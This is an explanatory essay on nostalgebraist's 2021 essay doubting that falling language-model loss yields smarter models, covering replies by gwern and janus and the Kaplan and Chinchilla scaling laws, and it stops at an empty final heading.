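# nostalgebraist's "larger language models may disappoint you" and the doubt that lower loss means more capable models

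## The argument for scaling language models and the step nostalgebraist doubted

*larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, is about what happens to text-predicting neural networks as developers make them larger. It appeared in November 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum where many members worry about the risks of advanced AI. Researchers had already shown that these networks get better at predicting text in a very regular way as they grow. Some people on the forum saw this steady improvement as a plausible route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. nostalgebraist agreed that prediction would keep improving but doubted that this would make the models much smarter, at least at any cost somebody might actually pay.

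### How language models learn, and what loss measures

A language model (LM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters (often billions of numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The first, general stage of training, on a large body of text, is called pretraining. To generate text with the trained model, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

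Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. The penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss is the average penalty over the text. For example, if a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the penalties using natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.46 "nats". With logarithms to base 2, the same loss is 2.11 "bits", a difference that matters later. If a better model raised the last probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the loss would drop to 1.23 nats.

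Lower loss is better, but loss can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can know in advance how a reported coin toss landed, so even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.69 nats there. The loss a perfect predictor would still have is called the irreducible loss.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss followed a simple formula in model size, amount of data and amount of computation. Such a fitted formula is called a scaling law. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by only about 0.95, but the trend held over more than six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) with no sign of bending. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curves must flatten eventually. They also left open whether lower loss brings better performance on tasks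 that people care about, and suspected that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and a disappointing paper

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had up to 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3, from May 2020, worked in much the same way but had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), covers eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained each of them on 300 billion tokens, so readers can compare model sizes with the amount of training text held constant.

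The "few-shot" in the title refers to testing a model by giving it some solved examples, usually 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one to complete. The model's parameters don't change. GPT-2 had managed some tasks without examples. GPT-3 could also make use of examples, and the larger the model, the more they helped. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion whose participants found it remarkable that this came from scale alone. Several of them expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

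nostalgebraist came to all this as a heavy user. From the GPT-2 days onward nostalgebraist ran a bot on the blogging site Tumblr, which other users called Frank, and moved it to a bigger model whenever one became available: 774 million parameters, then 1.5 billion, 2.7 billion and 6.1 billion. By the time of the 2021 essay the bot had written 80,138 posts. (It ended its days, as nostalgebraist recalled in 2025, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.)

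nostalgebraist (2020) first responded to GPT-3 with irritation, in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, written immediately after the GPT-3 paper came out. One complaint was that GPT-3 is just a bigger GPT-2. GPT-2 had shown the power of size before people knew about it, but by 2020 everybody in the field did. nostalgebraist also criticized the evidence. The paper had dozens of graphs of test scores against model size but almost nothing on whether a model keeps learning as it reads more examples. On one well-known set of language tests, most of the gain came with the first example. nostalgebraist was far more interested in an experiment in which GPT-3 read the definition of a made-up word and had to use it in a sentence. That experiment got only six trials and a brief mention, even though the model apparently succeeded every time.

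gwern, another pseudonymous writer and a prominent advocate of scaling, replied that these were the quibbles of a difficult journal referee. In gwern's view the scaling curves and the new ability to learn from examples were the point of the paper, and their implications for AI risk were obvious. Daniel Kokotajlo made a milder version of the same objection: the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that more scale would bring more general abilities, and now OpenAI had confirmed it.

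A third commenter, dxu, argued from the paper's own graphs. nostalgebraist had read many of them as nearly flat by 175 billion parameters, with a gap remaining to models fine-tuned (trained further) on the particular task. dxu pointed to other tasks where small models did poorly and large ones suddenly improved. Arithmetic scores, for instance, hardly rose up to 6.7 billion parameters and then climbed fast. nostalgebraist thought most of these jumps were noise, and the two gave up on agreeing about the graphs. One of the supposedly flat tasks was judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Matt Brockman later closed half of GPT-3's gap on it by rewording the input, so that curve had partly measured the wording of the test. This weakens nostalgebraist's pessimistic reading of the graph and supports the complaint that the paper was a poor guide to what the model could do.

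nostalgebraist had in fact said something close to this in the summer of 2020: a disappointing paper is different from a disappointing model. The comparison was with scientists who discover a superintelligent alien and report only that it gets an average IQ score when very drunk and distracted by several games of chess. In a later review of the 2020 post, nostalgebraist stood by the criticism of the few-shot results and dropped some of the rest, including a gripe about the name "GPT-3" and the remark that this was about the least interesting paper of its kind imaginable. There was a further admission. nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting as a practical tool, and was taken aback when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers on exactly that basis.

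### The 2021 draft and the enthusiasts' four steps

The 2021 essay covers some of the same ground more carefully, though it is a strange document to hold anyone to. nostalgebraist drafted it in July 2021 and published it incomplete on 26 November, warning that it was unlikely ever to be finished and that its author no longer fully endorsed every claim. Notes from the day of publication mark some places where nostalgebraist had learned of new evidence, but none is next to the forecast. Two sections that never got beyond a note were going to examine the evidence that GPT-3 is smarter than GPT-2, which is unfortunate because the argument depends on that evidence.

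nostalgebraist wrote from between two camps. One worried that the first superhuman AI might be a GPT-like model; the other shrugged at a sudden leap in what machines could do. The essay is mainly a reply to the worried camp, and it first sets out their argument, which gwern and a writer called bmk had made in roughly this form:

1. Loss will keep falling. More computation and more data are enough to lower it, without new ideas (except perhaps in hardware), so somebody will do it.
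2. Loss could fall all the way to the irreducible level. The models might instead stall once only the hardest patterns are left, but there was little evidence either way.
3. Perfect prediction of text would require a large share of all human abilities. A model that can't write a textbook on étale cohomology, a forbidding area of pure mathematics, is losing a little on texts about it. The same goes for translating between any two languages, or for imitating each member of a panel of leading economists.
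4. Loss falls fast enough to make models noticeably smarter within feasible budgets.

### gwern's case for the fourth step

gwern had once doubted the fourth step too. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which gwern wrote in 2020 in response to GPT-3, is in good part an explanation of why the doubt went away.

The argument starts from what a model still has to learn at each level of loss. Blind guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning the letter frequencies lowers that to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Near 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. (gwern offers these figures only as illustration.) After that, the skills get harder to learn and each lowers the loss by less. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than at random, lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering over several paragraphs that a character has died lowers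 it by far less than that. People reach around 0.7 bits per character, and gwern's thesis is that the gap between a decent model and a person consists of such skills, including physical common sense, understanding other people's schemes and following an argument, which would make the last bits the most valuable.

For years this argument struck gwern as a magic trick. Computer science has plenty of methods that can solve everything in theory but need a computer bigger than the universe. Learning logic from text might take more text than exists. The models might have to grow by 100 orders of magnitude, or they might keep learning facts and surface style without ever learning to reason.

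GPT-3, a model 117 times the size of GPT-2, put those worries to the test. After reading a few examples, gwern noted, it could do some arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and translate, although nobody had trained it on those tasks or built it to learn from examples. If the worries had been right, it should have produced smoother text and not much else. The scaling curves had not bent. GPT-3 was also cheap, since gwern put its training cost at about $5 million, and the cost of going a hundred times further at no more than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's.

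gwern also put numbers on the gain. GPT-2's loss was about 3.3 and GPT-3's about 1.73, so the loss had roughly halved. Another thousandfold increase in computation would take it to about 1.24, a further drop of some 30%. If the halving had brought so much, what would the next 30% bring? There is a slip here, because the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 comes from a formula in nats. In nats GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, and the fall to GPT-3 is nearer a quarter. This doesn't hurt the argument, and arguably helps it. On the corrected figures, the next thousandfold would lower the loss by at least as large a proportion as the step that had just produced GPT-3. gwern didn't claim to know which abilities would follow, and knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's.

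### One order of magnitude or a hundred

nostalgebraist accepts the first three steps outright. They are fairly cheap to accept. The claim that loss will keep falling extends a well-measured trend, the claim about the irreducible level is only about what could happen, and the claim about human abilities concerns a perfect predictor that nobody has. None of them gives a rate. Suppose that enough scale really does turn a language model into an AGI. If one more order of magnitude makes a model appreciably smarter, the scaling projections are important news. If it takes 100, they are irrelevant, since a factor of 10^100 is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

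In another version of the worry, the abilities people associate with AGI all depend on the last small reduction in loss before the irreducible level. That reduction could be so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to distinguish it from sampling noise. A model could then achieve almost all of the possible reduction in loss and still lack those abilities.

This is surprisingly close to gwern's view, in which the deepest skills also correspond to tiny differences in loss. gwern sees that as a reason to keep scaling, while nostalgebraist expects a long wait. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that human-level prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation, a little over six orders of magnitude. The estimate rests on a guess that GPT-3 had about twice the loss of a human reader, and it extends the curve in a way that gwern called irresponsible. It is shaky, but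 nostalgebraist offers no rival estimate and uses the figure of 100 to illustrate how the fourth step could fail.

The dispute depends on the one data point that both sides had, which was whether GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. If it was, nostalgebraist wrote, the enthusiasts' argument would be a live concern, and if it wasn't, the argument would remain unresolved until more evidence came in. nostalgebraist thought the usual tests couldn't settle the question (on most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, the model did about as well as a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller). In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, gwern recalled that the consensus two years earlier had been "a disappointing paper" and observed that the curves still hadn't bent. That is evidence for the first step of the argument, which nostalgebraist had granted. gwern also observed that new abilities kept appearing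 with scale, which bears on the fourth step.

### What nostalgebraist predicted

The argument about rates, taken alone, supports suspending judgement. The forecast goes much further, and rests on a separate belief that scale mostly removes noise from abilities small models already have. Larger future models, nostalgebraist wrote, would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would probably let people fully automate all the routine language work that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, and people would make wonderful new things with them. But they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, "or indeed, really in any way that GPT-2 was not".

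Nostalgebraist predicted that it would become easier to get language models to produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, which even GPT-2 did frequently. But the models would remain weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and "little will come of it". Nostalgebraist allows, in the last item on the list, that language models might one day serve as components of an AGI.

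The list gives no dates or model sizes, and "smart in any way" can be read in many ways. If GPT-2 did something right once in a thousand tries and a later model does it every time, a defender could call that the same ability with less noise. The prediction about abstract reasoning is easier to check against what happened, and so is a later remark about GPT-4. In GPT-3's summary of a Harry Potter film, the headmaster, Dumbledore, dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing. nostalgebraist expected GPT-4 to make this sort of blunder a little less often, but was sure that it would still make it.

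## Why nostalgebraist expected little from lower loss, and the replies

nostalgebraist's forecast depends on a low opinion of the evidence that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. Most of that evidence came from prompting. nostalgebraist thought that prompting could miss real abilities in small models and exaggerate what they gain from getting bigger.

### Food at the end of the maze

Prompting tends to understate what a language model can do, and nostalgebraist thought it did so vastly. Food at the end of a maze gives a mouse a reason to solve it, but a language model has only been trained to guess how a text continues. Many of the people who wrote its training text were ignorant or careless, or just said odd things. If a prompt looks like the work of somebody who would get the answer wrong, a good predictor should get it wrong too.

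A model's score on a prompted test also reflects both its ability to do the task and its ability to identify the intended task from the prompt. Bigger models tend to improve at both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model identifies the task half the time and then gets 80% of the answers right, while a large model identifies it 95% of the time and then gets 85% right. If neither scores anything when it misidentifies the task, their test scores are 40% and 81%, so the score doubles while ability at the task itself rises by five percentage points.

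People can improve a prompt by hand, but this brings its own trouble. The tester is now using a good deal of human knowledge about language, so the test measures a person and a machine working together. The tester may also put far more effort into prompts for GPT-3 than into prompts for the smallest GPT-2. (nostalgebraist agreed that the small model probably wouldn't gain much from the attention, but nobody had checked.)

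The alternative is what nostalgebraist called ecological evaluation, which puts the model under direct pressure to use the ability. A researcher can fine-tune the model on solved examples of the task, or build an agent that plays a game containing text and relies on the language model to understand the text. If the model has an ability that helps in the game, the agent should learn to use it. nostalgebraist found it strange that researchers who did this mostly worked with small models, while those who cared about scale mostly used prompts.

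nostalgebraist was not very worried that fine-tuning might teach the ability rather than uncover it, because researchers had got the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only the bias terms, a small subset of the parameters. Conceptually, adjusting these terms only turns patterns the model already recognizes up or down.

evhub, a commenter, had the opposite worry: a model could have an ability that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning fails to reach. nostalgebraist replied that every test has this problem. A student who knows the material can easily fail a maths exam on a bad day, whereas a student who doesn't know it would need astronomical luck to get full marks. What sets training apart is that an optimization procedure is "leaving money on the table" if it doesn't use an ability the model has.

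Training gives a reason to expect that the ability will show up but doesn't guarantee it. That is enough for half of nostalgebraist's case, since fine-tuning can show that small models already have an ability. The forecast also depends on large models having no important further abilities, and failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists.

Another commenter defended few-shot prompting as a fair way to compare tasks. Anyone can write down some solved examples without knowing much about the task, so the amount of help stays roughly constant. If people could search for any prompt they liked, somebody might find one that gets GPT-3 to prove that P ≠ NP, a notoriously hard problem, but this would be worthless if the prompt contained the proof. This seems right, and it means that few-shot scores are a useful measure of how much a model can do with a fixed and modest amount of hinting,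 though a poor measure of what it can do at all.

### BERT and the translation prompts

One of nostalgebraist's two case studies of how much prompting misses uses BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. The GPT-3 paper included a BERT-Large fine-tuned in the standard way as a baseline for most of its tasks. Few-shot GPT-3, about 500 times bigger, did about as well on most of them. BERT was usually fine-tuned on more examples than the 10 to 100 in GPT-3's prompts, though on some of the benchmarks even the fine-tuned models had only a few hundred. nostalgebraist concluded that these weren't new feats of intelligence that appeared at GPT-3's size, since a far smaller model could already perform them when fine-tuned.

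This undercuts those scores as evidence that scale helps. But by nostalgebraist's own standards, the comparison is between a small model tested well and a large model tested badly. If prompting vastly understates what a model can do, a properly tested GPT-3 might have been far ahead of BERT. The two models also differ in more than size, because BERT reads the text on both sides of a gap, while GPT-3 reads only what came before. A better test would have been to fine-tune GPT models of several sizes on the same tasks and see how their scores changed with size.

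nostalgebraist did correct part of this discussion before publishing. The July draft asked whether a machine with no human helper would need to write its own prompts, and how much worse than a person it would be at this, and answered that no one knew. A note from November adds that prompt tuning and P-tuning shed some light on the question. In these methods, gradient descent (the procedure that trains neural networks) searches for a good prompt, which can consist of strings of numbers rather than words. No person has to supply knowledge of the language, and a tester can give the same treatment to a small model and a large one. So the choice between prompting and ecological evaluation was less stark than the July draft had made it look. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, suggested another way to take the human out, which was to have the model write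 its own prompts in ordinary language.

The other case study concerns translation. OpenAI had presented GPT-3's improvement with more examples as "meta-learning", meaning the model had learned how to learn a new task from its prompt. gwern took the same view in *The Scaling Hypothesis* and found it the most surprising thing about the model. But janus, a pseudonymous writer who had experimented extensively with GPT-3, found that the examples in a translation prompt mostly show the model what the tester wants. Reynolds and McDonell similarly found that a well-written prompt with no examples could significantly outperform one with a few examples on GPT-3, so in such cases the examples seemed to locate a task the model had already learned.

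This is plausible, since nobody could learn French from ten sentences, and later work fits it. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation*, Garcia, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave five high-quality translations to a model trained only on text in which no sentences were matched to their translations. The model beat the best system from a 2021 competition in English–Chinese news translation. The five examples can't have contained much Chinese, so the ability must have come from pretraining. But the result also shows that a few examples can be enough to get specialist performance from a model, so prompting looks less hopeless than nostalgebraist thought.

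janus didn't dismiss meta-learning altogether. GPT-3 clearly picks up new information from a story, such as the personality of a character, and janus saw learning from examples as a special case of this. A made-up word with a definition, the experiment that had interested nostalgebraist in 2020, is similar. The model can't have learned that word in advance.

### What nostalgebraist thought scale does

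After discounting the test scores, nostalgebraist relied on long experience with the Tumblr bot. Moving from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion made an almost imperceptible difference. At 6.1 billion, the bot felt a little smarter than at the start, but nostalgebraist couldn't name anything new it had learned to do, only that it stayed coherent for longer. It had started writing occasional posts in other languages at 2.7 billion, but probably because the training text had changed.

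On this view, a bigger model gets slightly better at every kind of text at once, so its failures become rarer but no less senseless. The bot could seem to reason abstractly for several sentences and then flatly contradict itself, or get a fact right, then wrong, then right again. nostalgebraist saw no stable set of skills in this behavior, only successful and failed imitations of thousands of different people.

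Part of the argument that abilities improve evenly rests on the shape of the loss. The penalty is a convex function of the probability assigned to the correct token, and it is much steeper at low probabilities than at high ones. A model can therefore reduce its loss more by improving where it does badly than where it already does well. If training improves the worst skills first, no ability should lag far behind and then suddenly catch up.

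This works for a single token but not necessarily for a whole body of text, because loss is an average and some kinds of text are rare. Here is an example that isn't nostalgebraist's. Raising a correct token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers its loss by 0.693 nats, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.118. But suppose the model is bad at 1% of the text and good at the other 99%. Weighted by frequency, the reductions are 0.007 and 0.117 nats, so improving on the common text lowers the average loss about 17 times as much. The model can therefore learn the rare skill later, unless the rare text makes up at least about 15% of the data or is much easier to improve on.

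So the shape of the loss doesn't guarantee even progress. A rare skill could stay poor over a wide range of model sizes and improve quickly once the common text has little left to offer. The skills that gwern cared about most are of this kind, since each contributes very little to the average loss. (Real skills overlap, of course, and a rare one might come almost free with a common one.)

nostalgebraist also had some direct evidence for continuity. Somebody had remarked that models with 3 billion parameters understand the order of the US presidents, and nostalgebraist felt rather offended on behalf of smaller ones. The test was to give a model a list of the presidents with their dates in office, from Washington to Trump, and to record its predictions for the first token of each new name. The smaller GPT-2 models gave the right answer a low probability, but it was often among their ten likeliest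 tokens. Somebody who only checked the first guess would have seen no knowledge at all.

I think this is good evidence that a pass mark can make gradual learning look sudden, but weaker evidence that the small models had learned the order of the presidents. The first token is usually a first name, and many presidents have common ones like John, James and William. A model that had learned only common American names would also rank the right answer in its top ten fairly often. nostalgebraist never finished the section, so it lacks a comparison with a shuffled list, which would have helped.

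A commenter called sid asked whether there must be some point at which a model first gains an ability, since a bad enough model produces gibberish. nostalgebraist answered that there is such a point if you define the ability as yes or no, but that the apparent sudden change is almost always "an artifact of the map, not a part of the territory". Scores rise gradually from chance to 1% better than chance and then to 2% better, and the model has usually been improving for a while by the time a person notices.

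Even a clean score can be hard to interpret. If a model gets half the answers wrong on a maths exam, it might never have learned the methods those questions need, or it might know them but make mistakes in the working. The prompt might not make clear that it should give correct answers, or the model might be imitating a mediocre student. Random sampling might also have picked an unlucky token. More scale would affect each of these causes differently, and it might do nothing to stop the model from imitating a mediocre student.

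Some readers wondered if the senseless failures were the model's fault. One suggested typical sampling, a better way of choosing tokens. nostalgebraist had tried it on the bot but went back to the old method after a few days, as users had noticed the posts getting worse. Daniel_Eth pointed out that people say similar things in dreams or after a stroke. Perhaps a human mind is chaotic in the same way but stays coherent far more of the time. If so, making failures rarer might be most of what it takes to get from a language model to a person.

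### janus on small improvements that multiply

Pessimism about scaling was uncommon on LessWrong. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, from January 2022, describes nostalgebraist's posts as the only pessimistic arguments its author had seen there or on the Effective Altruism Forum. janus, one of the enthusiasts, called nostalgebraist's essay the best post about language models in a long time and agreed that the fourth step of the enthusiasts' argument was the crux. But janus expected sudden jumps in what models can do, even if each prediction improves smoothly.

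One reason is that many tasks are close to all-or-nothing. Janus thinks the most important case is whether a model is reliable enough to work inside a larger system that extends its abilities. A model might make too many errors for the system to work at all, while one ten times larger might be just good enough.

The other reason is that errors compound. Say a task takes 100 steps and one bad step ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^100:

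| Success at each step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 0.003% |
| 99% | about 37% |
| 99.9% | about 90% |

The model in the top row is useless for this task. The one in the middle could be worth using with a few extra tricks, and the one at the bottom mostly works. Rare errors are also easier to design around than constant ones. janus and some collaborators had seen something like this in GPT-3, where larger models were dramatically better at solving maths problems in several steps but improved more gradually at solving them in one step.

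janus called the calculation a simplification, and it is one, because real errors aren't always fatal or independent. But there is a version of it that needs neither assumption. If only one answer is acceptable, and it is n tokens long, then the probability that the model produces it is exactly e^(−nL), where L is the model's average loss on that answer. For the three rows of the table, L is about 0.105, 0.010 and 0.001 nats. Going from the second row to the third saves less than 0.01 nats per token and raises the success rate from 37% to 90%. A reduction in loss that hardly shows up on a scaling curve can therefore matter a lot in practice, if it falls on the right tokens.

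This argument is a serious problem for the forecast because it holds even if nostalgebraist is right that scale only removes noise. Removing enough noise still turns a model that can't finish a long task into one that can. Most people who wanted the task done would not care whether the larger model was smart in a new way.

nostalgebraist thanked janus and admitted not having thought of the argument. The concession was partial, though. Writing a page of text also takes hundreds of steps, so why does the quality of ordinary writing improve so smoothly? nostalgebraist suggested that a slightly odd word rarely ruins a text, and that even small models choose an acceptable word nearly every time. Compounding produces a jump only when scale carries a model through the critical range, such as the one between 90% and 99.9%.

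nostalgebraist added that, by continuity, this has to happen somewhere for any task with many steps. It might even explain the sudden rise in GPT-3's arithmetic scores. GPT models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a series of layers. If arithmetic needs several operations in a row, an error in any layer could make the answer wrong. janus liked this idea and wanted to test whether such tasks depend unusually strongly on the number of layers.

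### Whether the models reason or remember

janus was more puzzled by the claim that little would come of the models' abstract reasoning. Nothing else in the essay seemed to imply it. With a good prompt, GPT-3 could often reproduce a chain of thought about a completely new situation just as it had occurred to janus, who had counted those thoughts as abstract reasoning at the time. janus also mentioned object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody is looking at them. GPT-2 was bad at it, and somebody might have concluded that language models always would be, but GPT-3 didn't struggle much. This is close to a direct counterexample to the claim that GPT-3 isn't smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, although nostalgebraist could call it another case of less noise.

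nostalgebraist answered with two arguments, and called them speculative and hand-wavy. One comes from introspection. When nostalgebraist thinks, a "babbler" produces a stretch of confident inner monologue, and then a "critic" asks whether it makes sense and usually throws it away. GPT resembles the babbler. By the time a bad argument is recognizable as bad, GPT has already written it down and has to continue from there. A sufficiently good language model would need to do the critic's job internally, but nostalgebraist took the human arrangement as weak evidence that it's better to put the language model inside a larger system.

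janus reasoned this way when writing but not when talking, and thought that the individual monologues already looked like general intelligence. Besides, the argument is compatible with much of what the enthusiasts believed. janus expected people to build an AGI around a GPT model, so the need for a critic was not much of an objection. Nor does the critic have to be a separate program. A model can write criticism of its own draft into the text and then try again, which is roughly what reasoning models later learned to do.

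The other argument is that transformers mostly memorize. nostalgebraist thought they first learn simple regularities, such as English syntax, and then use these to store an enormous amount of training text in compressed form. To continue a new text, a model would average over the many stored texts that resemble it. This kind of compression doesn't require understanding. nostalgebraist couldn't summarize Grothendieck's abstract treatise on algebraic geometry, but an ordinary file-compression program can make it much smaller. Search and recursion, by contrast, seemed very awkward to fit into a transformer. At some scale the models would have to learn real abstraction or stop improving, but they had so much left to memorize that this weakness would stay hidden for a long time.

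The two had a small experiment to argue about. janus had asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five integers:

| Prompt | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| A description in plain English, no examples | 28% |
| Ten solved examples | 50% |
| Written like Python documentation, no examples | 76% |

The Python prompt contains no extra information about how to sort, so the model can't have learned anything from it. janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned the deep pattern but failed to access it under the other prompts, or perhaps fell back on a worse strategy. nostalgebraist doubted that the model had a sorting procedure at all. It had probably compressed many programming tutorials containing short lists, and an average over these would usually put a few small numbers in order. nostalgebraist's evidence was that GPT-3's ability to sort depended on the wording of the prompt, while its grasp of English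 syntax does not.

The numbers fit both explanations. Longer lists would be a better test, since tutorials contain few of them and a real procedure should still work. Another test is whether the differences between prompts disappear in better models. They apparently do for lists of five integers, which davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, sorts very well with any kind of prompt. On lists of ten, its accuracy is about 60% with either the plain or the Python prompt and only about 25% after 32 examples. The Python wording no longer has an advantage, but examples now do harm, which is odd under either explanation.

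In a second reply, janus said the two of them mainly disagreed about how far compressed memorization would extend towards general intelligence before its flaws began to show. janus thought it would be worth writing down specific predictions on which they differed, and that the more optimistic side should probably go first. But the predictions would depend on how people might build larger systems around GPT, which janus was very reluctant to discuss in public.

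## What the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws say about how far loss can fall

nostalgebraist accepted in 2021 that loss would keep falling, but had pointed out a year earlier that the supply of data might become a problem quite soon. The worry came from a contradiction between two of the Kaplan laws.

### Two laws that cross

Kaplan and colleagues fitted one law for the lowest loss that a given amount of computation can buy, and another for the lowest loss that any model can reach on a given amount of text:

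- L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050
- L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

D is the number of tokens, and C is computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.

The laws can conflict because the best way to use a given amount of computation also determines how much text the model reads. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into a bigger model. With ten times the computation, the model should grow about fivefold and the text only about twofold.

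"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicts that the best use of a million petaflop/s-days, roughly 270 times GPT-3's training budget, is to train on about 1.45 trillion tokens, which would give a loss of 1.33 nats. But the paper's law for dataset size gives 1.41 nats as the lowest loss any model can reach on that much text, even with unlimited computation. So at least one of the two laws must fail before budgets reach that size.

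Kaplan and colleagues noticed this themselves. They put the crossing point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, released four months later, used more than a third of that computation. They also conjectured that a model at the crossing point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, so the loss there, about 1.7 nats, would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

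### The extractor and the quarry

OpenAI's follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), offers a different explanation, which nostalgebraist found much more intuitive. A small model learns only part of what it could from each token. It would learn more with further training, but at small scales it takes less compute to lower the loss by using a bigger model, which learns more from every token. Under the Kaplan laws, a developer should stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach.

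This stops working once a model is big enough to get within that 10% on its first pass through the text. A larger model then has little left to extract, so the developer needs more text. nostalgebraist compared this to a quarry, where a better extractor gets the stone out faster but can't get out more than the quarry holds. The curve of best loss against computation should therefore bend and join the slower law for data.

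The follow-up tested this mainly on small images and presented it only as a plausible hypothesis. For language, it compared the learning curves of the GPT-3 models with an estimate of the data law, and nostalgebraist thought the largest model was already close to the limit. There also didn't seem to be much more text to train on. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, while OpenAI's version of the whole of Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web, had 410 billion. nostalgebraist concluded that a noticeably smarter GPT-4 would probably have to learn from other media as well as text, though this didn't make the scaling hypothesis false. gwern suggested selecting the most informative text instead of training on random samples, but nostalgebraist feared there would soon be too little text to discard any.

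### The Chinchilla formula

In March 2022, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues) found that developers had been training their models on far too little text. The researchers trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text.

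Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run, so they measured the loss for shorter training partway through longer runs, when the learning rate was still too high. Those losses were higher than a short run with its own schedule would have reached, which distorted the estimate of how best to split compute between model size and training data.

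Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula for loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The next term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the last is the penalty for having finite text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. To test the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues spent the same computation on Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size and read over four times as much text:

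| Model | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from the data term. Under this formula, making Gopher infinitely large without adding training data would reduce its size term to zero and its loss to 1.941, still slightly worse than Chinchilla's.

The margin there is only 0.004 nats, though, and it doesn't survive a closer look at the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the published formula fitted them badly. One cause was rounding: the data exponent was 0.2849 in the paper's source files but 0.28 in print. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early. Here are the losses that the corrected coefficients imply:

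| Coefficients | Gopher | Infinite model on Gopher's text | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1.993 | 1.941 | 1.937 |
| Before rounding | 1.967 | 1.914 | 1.921 |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.000 | 1.949 | 1.974 |

With either correction, the infinite model has a lower predicted loss than Chinchilla. But Chinchilla's is still lower than Gopher's, and in the refit Gopher's data term is still more than twice its size term, so the practical advice still holds. The printed formula implied that Chinchilla should have had about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, based on their other two methods. The refitted formula gives about 20, in agreement with those methods.

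Other checks have mostly supported that ratio. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to a different body of text and got 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens for Gopher's compute budget, almost exactly what DeepMind had chosen. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the reported model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15%, but this hardly affected the result. However, according to Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, the fitting method most popular with developers overestimates the ideal amount of text for Meta's Llama 3 by about 60%. That mistake would waste only 6.5% of the budget, because loss changes slowly near the optimum.

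*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the gain from following the new advice was equivalent to 1.75 times the computation for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and 4 times for one on the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in the curve of best loss against computation, two months before gwern remarked that the curves still hadn't bent. nostalgebraist suspected that the bend was the expected switch to the slower data law.

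### "chinchilla's wild implications"

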